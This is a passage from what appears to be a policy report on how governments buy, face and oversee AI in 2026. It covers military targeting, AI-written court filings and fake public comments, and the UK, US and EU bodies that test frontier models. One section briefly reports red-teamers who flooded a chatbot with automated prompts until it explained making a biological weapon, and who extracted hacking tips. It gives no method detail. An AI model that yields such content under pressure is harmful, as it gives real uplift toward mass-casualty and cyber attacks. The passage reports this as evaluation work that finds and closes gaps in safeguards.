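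One strike in the war hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

These explanations call for different remedies. Outdated intelligence can mislead officers whether or not they use a computer, and the remedy is to update the records. If somebody raised a warning and commanders ignored it, the fault lies in the chain of command. If automation bias led officers to approve the target, they need more time and training to check the system's suggestions. All three could have happened together, since a faster system acts on old information sooner and leaves less time to object.

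The military confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the war and said that people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. That assurance means little unless we know how much time those people had to review each target. If 20 officers working 12-hour shifts had reviewed 1,000 targets in a day, they would have had about 14 minutes for each. Planners may have checked many of the targets long before the war, so the real figure could be much higher. Only the Pentagon knows that figure. To show whether AI made mistakes more likely, it would also have to compare the error rate with that of earlier campaigns.

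Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. This fits the evidence in the California case, which showed that the company can't see what the military asks Claude to do. There are good reasons for that secrecy, but it blocks the learning that iterative deployment relies on, because neither the developer nor the public could find out whether Claude had contributed to a disaster.

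### What a large customer gains

Some people think buying AI strengthens the state, because a large customer can shape a product and learn about it from the inside. The Pentagon's experience partly supports them. Before its dispute with Anthropic, it had obtained special versions of Claude on looser terms than the public got. It also changed the industry's terms faster than most regulators have. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

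The Pentagon used that leverage to remove a developer's limits. A government could instead use its buying power to strengthen oversight, for example by refusing to buy any model whose maker did not let outsiders test it. Being a large customer gives a government more power, but its leaders decide how to use it. A government that wants a product badly may also be reluctant to impose safety rules that would delay it.

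The evidence is mixed on how well the government understands the models it uses. Before the military approves a new Claude model, its staff and cloud companies test the model with prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with people's. These tests are useful practice, and Anthropic doesn't supervise them. But according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), the government's lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department couldn't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware.

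The lawyers had reason to stress this because it helped justify the label. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that two of the appeals judges had also suggested in May that the unpredictability of AI and distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify it. If the lawyers were right, the Pentagon had learned in two years as a major customer whether Claude did its job well, but not how to rule out hidden faults. Ruling out such faults will matter more with stronger AI. It is also unclear how much of what the military learns from its tests reaches the civilian bodies that might regulate these models.

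Smaller agencies have far less bargaining power, so the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, negotiates prices once for all of them. It also runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try models from several companies. This gives an agency with five AI projects some of the advantages of a large customer. Because the platform is shared, GSA could also suspend Anthropic's models for every agency on it at once when the president's order came. Agencies that had already tested their work on a second model could continue, but those that had built everything around Claude had to start again.

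## AI-written demands on courts, agencies and consultations

Agencies can choose which AI they buy, but not which AI people use to write to them. Anyone can now use AI to draft a lawsuit, a request for government records or an objection to a planned rule in a few minutes, and officials still have to read it. In US federal courts, new cases involving someone without a lawyer have risen by almost 80%. AI probably contributed, though nobody has measured how much.

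### Effort as a hidden limit

Many public procedures are open to everyone, but few people use them because they take so much time or expertise. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by mySociety, a British charity that builds civic websites, lists planning objections, letters to members of parliament, records requests and consultations as examples. Officials could promise to consider every submission because most people would never send one. Language models remove much of the effort, and a chatbot may offer to draft a complaint before the user has thought of making one.

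AI reduces the work of writing a filing or comment more than the work of answering it. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) compare the courts with *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine that stopped taking stories in February 2023 after AI pushed submissions to five times the usual number. Federal courts can't stop accepting cases, and only Congress can give them more judges.

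In a hypothetical example, an office can handle 1,000 requests a week and receives 950, so it has no backlog. AI makes requests easier to write, and demand rises by 20% to 1,140. The backlog grows by 140 a week and reaches 7,280 after a year, more than seven weeks' work. If staff use AI to raise their own output by 10%, to 1,100, the backlog still grows by 40 a week. They need a 14% gain to keep up. The 26 minutes a day that British civil servants thought Copilot saved them would give them a gain of about 6%.

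If the requests are also longer and each takes 10% more time, the office can deal with only 909 a week and needs a gain of about 25%.

The effort of contacting politicians also showed them how much people cared about an issue. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, asks how he can know what matters to the public once AI cuts that effort to zero. Extra staff can't restore this evidence of how much people care.

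### Lawsuits without lawyers

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases filed since late 2004, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share was 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. They also counted docket entries, which are the motions, responses, orders and other items a court records during a case.

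| Measure | Before AI | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a self-represented party | About 11% | 16.8% |
| Self-represented cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days of a self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days of a case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 |

By mid-2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more early docket entries per court than before AI. The increase came from nearly twice as many cases and 38% more entries in each. In almost all the extra cases, the self-represented person was the plaintiff.

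The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* describes one of these plaintiffs, a Minnesota man who sued over his divorce. A court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month. Three months later he used ChatGPT and Claude to produce a typed complaint and 50 other filings. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the second complaint in a 14-page ruling and ordered staff to shred anything more he sent. Schiltz called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts".

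Overall, the courts still finished about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they had before the pandemic. Judges and clerks may be working faster or giving each document less attention, and it's impossible to tell which from the length of cases.

### How much of the rise AI caused

Shah and Levy have no comparison group, because every American with an internet connection got access to the same language models at the same time. They call their study descriptive and claim only that the pattern is hard to explain without AI.

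Three features of the rise support them. It was steep in types of case where people had often represented themselves before and where much of the work is writing the complaint, such as civil rights and foreclosure. There was almost no rise in patent cases and other complex fields. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before AI.

The third piece of evidence is the text of the complaints. Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, commercial software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

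This test provides limited evidence about self-represented people because its sample mixes their complaints with lawyers' and comes from a public archive that underrepresents complaints they filed. It shows that AI-written text has become common in federal complaints, but not that AI wrote the additional complaints.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt was rising, and people who fall behind on their bills often end up in court and can't pay a lawyer. In 2025, the year of the largest increase, the federal government also dropped many of the cases it used to bring on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination, so more people may have had to sue for themselves.

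Neither explanation is easy to rule out, but the evidence for the debt argument is mixed. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's data as showing that the share rose from 10% to 14% after the 2008 financial crisis. But *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that in the courts' own annual tables, the share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. The retreat of federal enforcement better explains part of the jump in 2025, but it can't explain the rise in 2024.

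Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, which can wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language. But Pangram flagged almost nothing from before 2023, when such people were presumably suing too, so it seems more likely here to miss AI text that somebody has reworded than to flag human writing.

A second study, *The New Pro Se* (2026), reports that self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before generative AI and 6,423 after it, so about 35% of the later cases were additional. Its detection method flagged 13.9% of the later complaints in two large categories, after allowing for false alarms and leaving out complaints written on standard forms. If that rate held for all the later cases, and none of the plaintiffs with AI-drafted complaints would have sued without AI, detectable AI drafting would explain roughly 40% of the increase. The rest could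 include AI text that the method missed, people who asked a chatbot for advice and then filled in a form, and causes unrelated to AI.

In Vermont, several causes combined to raise the number of self-represented cases from about 45 a year to 1,121 in the 2024 fiscal year. Nearly all the growth came from immigrants asking the court to make the immigration agency decide long-delayed applications. Online guides told them to draft the papers with AI, pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check them, and file in Vermont because its court was quick. These people would have had no reason to sue if the agency had decided their applications on time, but many of them might not have managed to sue without AI.

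### Access to justice

More lawsuits can be good if they come from people with valid claims who previously didn't sue. Michael Scudder, a federal appeals judge quoted by The Decoder, wrote that AI offers "great promise" for people who can't afford a lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites estimates that about three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve someone without a lawyer.

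It is less clear that these people are getting better results. Shah and Levy found little change in the outcomes of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Outright wins stayed below 1%, settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and dismissals rose from about 60% to 63%. Because there were many more cases, the number of settlements more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Some of those people probably got money or a decision they would otherwise have gone without.

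*The New Pro Se* found that the complaints it flagged as AI-drafted cited more law but were no more likely to win and more likely to be dismissed. People who turn to AI may have weaker cases, so this doesn't show that AI made their complaints worse. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said it was unclear whether people were receiving greater access to justice "in a substantive sense".

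Georgetown Law objects to describing people without lawyers as a burden on the courts, and docket figures partly support the objection. Cases with lawyers also have more entries than before, and they outnumber self-represented cases about five to one. If the mid-2025 rates held all year in every district, longer cases with lawyers added roughly 880,000 early docket entries, compared with about 570,000 from the growth in self-represented cases. An entry in a self-represented case probably takes a judge longer, since judges must read these filings generously and often work out what the person is asking for. But a court that tried to manage only self-represented filings would miss a large part of its extra paperwork.

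Shah and Levy expect the effect to be stronger in state courts because the rules there are simpler and the fees lower, but they have not yet tested this. Many people without lawyers in state courts are defendants, such as tenants facing eviction. If AI helps them answer claims they used to ignore, courts will have to hear arguments in cases they once decided by default. That would take more time, but the decisions would probably be fairer.

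### The search for flooding in 12 countries

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for similar surges elsewhere. They define flooding as an AI-driven rise in the number or complexity of requests that puts a service under substantial strain. They used language models to help search 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries, and found 2,288 services to consider. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, demand had changed accordingly, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

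That left 84 cases in 11 countries. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them. The search can't show how common flooding is, because it would miss any surge that nobody had publicly linked to AI. Officials may also sometimes blame AI for a rise that had other causes, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

The word "agentic" usually refers to AI that acts on its own, but in 87% of the cases people used a language model to write text and then submitted it by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign of agents navigating government websites on their own, though some may have gone unnoticed. An official can often recognise AI-written text in a long letter, but an agent that fills in a short form may leave no visible trace.

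Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German social courts, which decide disputes over benefits, were more than 4,000 pages long. Several of those courts attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI. In Brazil, some people used AI-generated medical certificates to apply for disability benefits.

The strain has been moderate so far. Schmitz and colleagues think the danger is greatest where a successful request is worth money, the law obliges officials to process it, and difficult paperwork used to keep people away. Courts and tax offices fit that description.

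These findings give some support to early deployment. Governments are learning which procedures depend on requests taking effort to make, while people still have to submit most of them themselves. They could use this warning to prepare for agents that handle the whole process, but few have done so. Governments responded in some way in 56% of the cases, mostly with narrow measures such as guidance on using AI, and the redesigns were all small.

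### Records requests after staff cuts

A backlog can grow because an agency has lost staff, even if AI hasn't increased demand. US federal agencies' backlog of requests for documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) grew by 27% in 2025. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) links the growth to staff cuts. The Department of Education lost 54% of the people who handled requests, and the Department of Veterans Affairs lost 39% and saw its backlog more than double, from 1,539 requests to 3,549.

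With 39% fewer staff, each remaining person has to do 64% more work to keep up with the same number of requests. If the invented office lost 39% of its output while still receiving 950 requests a week, its backlog would grow by 340 a week, more than twice as fast as after the 20% rise in demand.

The committee surveyed 193 people who handle or recently handled requests, and 46% said they had received some written by AI. Another 50% didn't know. Of those who had received them, 58% thought they made up no more than a tenth of the total. Staff said they recognised them by odd or overly formal language, or because 50 to 100 arrived within minutes. As the committee points out, ordinary software could write and send requests in bulk long before ChatGPT, so some of these may not have involved AI.

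One respondent's agency had laid off the team that took in requests and had received none since February 2025. Judging by its records alone, that agency has no problem with demand. Anyone measuring AI's effect on an office therefore needs to know how many people work there as well as how many requests it records.

### The letters to the Los Angeles air regulator

The letters described at the start of the report are the best-known case of officials losing trust in a public consultation. The South Coast Air Quality Management District had spent nearly two years on its rules for gas heaters. The rules would have required electric models to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and would have charged manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance. The district estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

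Matt Klink, the consultant who hired the advocacy platform CiviClick, is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. CiviClick's chief executive said the company contacted more than half a million people in the region to produce the 20,000 emails. After the 7–5 vote, the board sent the rules back to a committee.

Takemura reports that several of the emails came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Two people confirmed to the district's staff that they had sent their letters, unlike the three supposed senders who knew nothing about theirs.

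Even if those five people were a random sample, the true share of false letters could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They may not be typical, because someone who discovers that a stranger used their name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending a letter.

The district never established that AI wrote the letters, but whether the residents named on them consented matters more. A resident who asks AI to write a letter and agrees with the result is still giving a real opinion, whereas a letter that a campaign sends in a resident's name without asking is fake even if a person wrote it.

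There is also no proof that the letters changed the vote. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", and insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But Klink had a service to promote, and the insiders could not know why members voted as they did. *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (Legal Planet, 2026), written by someone who watched the meeting, reports that many members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes, and that one said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town".

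But members had also heard from real opponents. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Local governments also opposed the proposal, and the board faced the threat of a federal lawsuit. Changing one vote would only have produced a tie, which normally defeats a proposal, so the letters probably had to sway at least two members to decide the outcome.

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Investigators could get records from CiviClick and contact far more of the supposed senders to find out how many had agreed to the letters.

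### Fake comments before generative AI

People could fake millions of public comments without language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced more than 8.5 million supporting repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A college student had used simple software to send 7.7 million opposing it under invented names.

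That is about 900 times as many fake comments as there were emails in Los Angeles, so AI did not create the problem, but it can make fake comments harder to find. Many of the fake comments in 2017 repeated the same wording, which helped investigators group them. A language model can word every letter differently at almost no cost, and CiviClick says it offers customers AI that personalises messages.

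The effect also depends on who reads the comments. The Commission's majority had already made its position clear, and US law required it to respond to important arguments but not to count supporters. The Los Angeles board includes local elected officials, who have good reason to care how many voters are angry. Mass letters can therefore influence them even without the kind of argument that persuaded voters in the persuasion experiments.

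California has since passed a law sponsored by Cabaldon. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), the law excludes AI systems from the meaning of "person" in the state's laws on public meetings and records, and was complete on 30 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) acknowledges that AI has also made it easier for people to take part, for example by helping them draft comments. The law would help an agency that received letters from an AI agent acting on its own, but it would do little about letters in a resident's name unless the agency could check whether the resident had agreed to them.

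### Fees, sorting and redesign

The quickest way to reduce demand is to make requests harder to submit again. Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from sending comments on energy policy. Such barriers often work, but fees and in-person appointments keep out poorer people first, including many whom AI had just helped to take part. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to rely on barriers because better systems take years to build and few agencies start building them before demand surges.

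British authorities can refuse information requests that are vexatious or too expensive to answer, but these powers may not suit AI-written requests. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*, they were not designed with such requests in mind.

AI can also help officials sort what they receive. Governments introduced AI tools in a quarter of the 84 flooding cases, for example to summarise opinions in consultation responses or to detect fake medical certificates. But interim guidance bars US federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that ban, sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges, or creating a lower court that handles the simplest ones mostly with AI.

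It is safer to start by using AI to sort claims than to decide them, but a tool that ranks a valid claim last can do as much harm as a wrong decision. A court could first test the tool on old cases and count how many successful claims it would have ranked low. This would give the court practical experience in supervising AI, which supporters of early deployment want governments to gain.

mySociety argues for changing the procedures themselves, and its proposals depend on who benefits from a request. When somebody applies for a grant or a benefit, the answer mostly helps that person, so an agency that can't handle everyone should choose openly whom to serve first. The UK's information regulator gives priority to complaints with a wider public benefit, and the British Academy partly uses a lottery to choose among grant applications that are good enough.

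When an agency publishes its answer to a records request, the next person who wants the same information doesn't have to ask. mySociety has an interest in this idea because it runs a website that publishes such answers, but the arithmetic is sound. If a fifth of the 1,140 weekly requests in the invented office asked for documents already online, and people found them there instead, demand would fall to 912 and the office could keep up with its original staff. A court can't do the same with most lawsuits, because each depends on its own facts.

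Planning disputes are harder because one side can win only if the other loses, and both can use AI to send more letters. mySociety recommends no longer treating the number of letters as a measure of public opinion. The Los Angeles board could instead have polled 1,000 randomly chosen residents, which would have measured support to within about three percentage points however many emails a campaign sent. Staff could then have read the letters only for facts and arguments. But the poll would have needed enough residents to answer, and only 5 of the 172 people the district contacted about their letters replied.

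## How public bodies have learned to test and restrain frontier AI

Most officials encounter AI through the tools they use or the letters they receive, but a few test the models themselves. Their record is the most direct evidence of whether experience with earlier AI prepares governments for stronger AI. Britain has built a strong testing body in about three years. Governments have found it harder to turn test results into decisions, especially in the United States, which cancelled its first testing rules in 2025 and improvised new ones in 2026.

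### Britain's testers

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the pace of AI progress surprised even them. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced a public institute to test frontier models. The government has backed it with £360 million, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Now called the AI Security Institute, it reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public supercomputers.

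The institute's testers try to make models do things their developers forbid. In a May 2026 session, four of them sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it explained how to make a biological weapon. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute reports these gaps in safeguards to the developers, which try to close them. It has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

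The best evidence that these skills carry over to stronger models comes from Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. The institute, which did not exist when ChatGPT came out, was the only government body outside the United States that got access for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

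This supports only part of the case for iterative deployment. The testers learned from direct access to models, often before public release, and didn't need the models to be widely used. Wide deployment probably helped indirectly, by making ministers willing to fund an institute.

The institute can tell a company that a safeguard fails, but it can't make the company delay a release. Developers don't tell it how they train their best models, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Its staff, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down far higher pay from AI companies. Several of its leaders came from those companies. To avoid a conflict of interest, its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after he joined. The institute has also publicly investigated a failure in one of its own tests.

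### The American centre

The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It started with about $10 million and signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

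The centre still gets $10 million a year. A loan raises that to about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British institute gets £66 million (about $88 million), which is six to nine times as much, and has more than three times the staff.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head.

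In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, and members of both parties objected. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let the centre publish its research (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the change.

The halt was partial. NIST's list of the centre's work includes later assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the second done jointly with the British institute, as well as draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from AI. Outsiders can therefore still read some of the centre's findings on Chinese models, but they have no recent assessments of American ones.

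Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several weaknesses and the American centre with none. The centre may report some findings privately, so the lack of credit is weak evidence about its skill, and Transformer writes that its staff are widely regarded as some of the best technical talent in Washington. The centre seems to lack money and standing more than ability.

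The centre's two duties can also conflict. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre should evaluate risks to national security and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If the centre found that an American model was dangerous, its finding would help the foreign regulators it is supposed to guard against.

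### The European office

The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers. It opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission. In 2025 the Commission counted more than 125 staff there, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and puts extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". As adopted, the Act lets the Commission demand information and evaluate models. From August 2026 it can also fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

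| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |
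| Access to models | By agreement, often before release | By agreement | By law, for models on the EU market |
| Published work | Test results and free testing software | Assessments of Chinese models, draft guidance | Voluntary code of practice for developers |

In April, however, it was the British testers, with no legal powers, who got access to Mythos. A right to evaluate models on the European market is of little use when the developer has not put the model on general sale. A reputation for good testing can be more useful, but only while developers choose to cooperate.

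### What followed ChatGPT

All three bodies opened after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but governments were already working on AI rules by then. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and national governments were discussing rules for general-purpose AI before most people had used a chatbot. The White House had published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. These efforts would have continued in some form without ChatGPT, which probably sped them up and turned them towards large language models. The British summit and institute are harder to imagine without it, although Sunak was also responding to what developers told him in private.

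Some of the quickest responses did not last. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later. Three days after that, he signed an order on removing barriers to AI development, which effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT by then, and wide use had helped to put AI on the political agenda, but it did not keep the rules in place when the president changed.

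The EU moved more slowly. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. In 2026 the EU revised the timetable for several duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* notes that the Act still depends on unfinished technical standards and on the capacity of institutions in each member state. Even so, the Act is a statute, which makes it harder to undo than an executive order.

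### How Washington responded to Mythos

Anthropic first released Mythos to only about 50 companies, yet the model changed American policy within weeks. Three days after the release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called finance leaders together to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media. The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to 120 companies, Platformer reported.

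A restricted release, with warnings from the companies with access, was therefore enough to alert officials. Those companies may have recognised the danger partly because they had worked with earlier models.

On 2 June Trump signed an order on access to models before their release. Its text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out three steps:

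1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer together choose the partners who get the model early.

This part of the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, which the administration cut after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

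The use of capability tests suggests that officials had learned from the limits of compute thresholds. Biden's order had covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵. Such thresholds are easy to apply in advance. A developer planning to use 5 × 10²⁵ operations would know that its model was below the American threshold and above the European one. But as Bengio and colleagues pointed out, these thresholds miss later improvements to a model. Testing what the model can do catches those improvements, though a developer can't predict the result of a secret test.

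Other parts of the order looked less well prepared. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relied on existing funds, and that some of its tasks resembled those in the order Trump had revoked. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the order put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws and gave only consulting roles to departments with much of the government's cybersecurity expertise. Gizmodo reported that some officials complained the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

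### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter told PBS. On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive had himself called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

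The shutdown lasted 19 days. On 26 June the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations, according to Stratfor, and both models returned on 1 July.

CAISI, the government testing centre meant to inform decisions like this one, seems to have tested the technology days before the shutdown, but Transformer reports that its results had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Officials had at least some of the technical evidence they needed, but no procedure required them to use it.

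OpenAI followed on 26 June with a restricted release of GPT-5.6, but said it did not want such restrictions to become the long-term default. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organisations had access, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

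The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, but it has kept the contents secret. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued a month later to find out what the framework contains, which companies take part and what its legal basis is (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

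*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the law and security site Lawfare, listed what outsiders still did not know in October. One question was whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose its early access to American models, and both countries would lose the benefit of its tests.

In early October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) then reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. ABC News found that some critics feared political interference with the centre's findings, while others hoped that being closer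 to the president would bring it more influence and money. As long as the centre can't publish its findings, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the move has led to interference or to greater influence and funding.

### Capacity, improvisation or both

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the administration has created a licensing system without asking Congress. He writes that no single step amounts to licensing, but that a company that has watched a rival lose its products will treat a "voluntary" request as an order. Conner plainly distrusts this president, but he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

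*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) is more favourable, treating the June order as a base on which to build a workable system of regulation. Olaizola Rosenblat's main criticism is that companies don't have to take part. Staff at the think tank IAPS likewise thought the order began to lay the institutional foundations for managing more capable models. Olaizola Rosenblat wrote a week before the Anthropic shutdown, so the assessment covers the order's design but not what officials did next.

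Officials showed in June that they can enforce limits on frontier AI. They used existing powers to take two of the world's most capable models off the market, acting faster than most regulators in any field can. A new law could have taken years. Officials then let the models return with stronger safeguards.

The same events show how little the government had prepared for the decision. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that officials had done "no preparatory work" and hired no experts because they had dismissed the risks. Khan served the president whose order Trump revoked, and he overstates the lack of expertise, since CAISI had able staff. But the centre's small budget and rapid changes of director support the rest of his complaint. If Biden's order had stayed in force, the government would have had about two and a half years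 of practice with developers' test results when Mythos appeared.

So the answer is both. The government could stop a model, but it had no settled way of deciding when it should. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, and offers a test for telling a proper process from officials doing as they like. A developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out:

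- which models the government will review
- how long a review can last
- who gets early access, and why
- how a developer can appeal
- what the public will learn

The June order's 30-day limit partly answers the second question, but the order doesn't specify when the 30 days begin or what happens when they end. De Mooy rejects the idea that national security requires so much secrecy. For decades, the government has published technical thresholds in export-control rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

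Future AI risks will probably be harder to handle case by case, as *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues. One reason may be that anyone can download some models, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed. The joint British and American assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could order Anthropic to switch off Mythos, but no one can recall a model that is already on thousands of computers. Testing such a model is still useful, because banks and hospitals can learn from the results what kinds of attack to prepare for.

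A bill that a House committee took up in June would give the American centre a basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million, and a separate draft would authorise $100 million. The legal basis may matter more than the money, because a statute setting out the centre's duties, including a duty to publish, would make the centre harder to sideline. A larger budget would not have stopped the White House from removing a director after four days.

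### International promises and national scorecards

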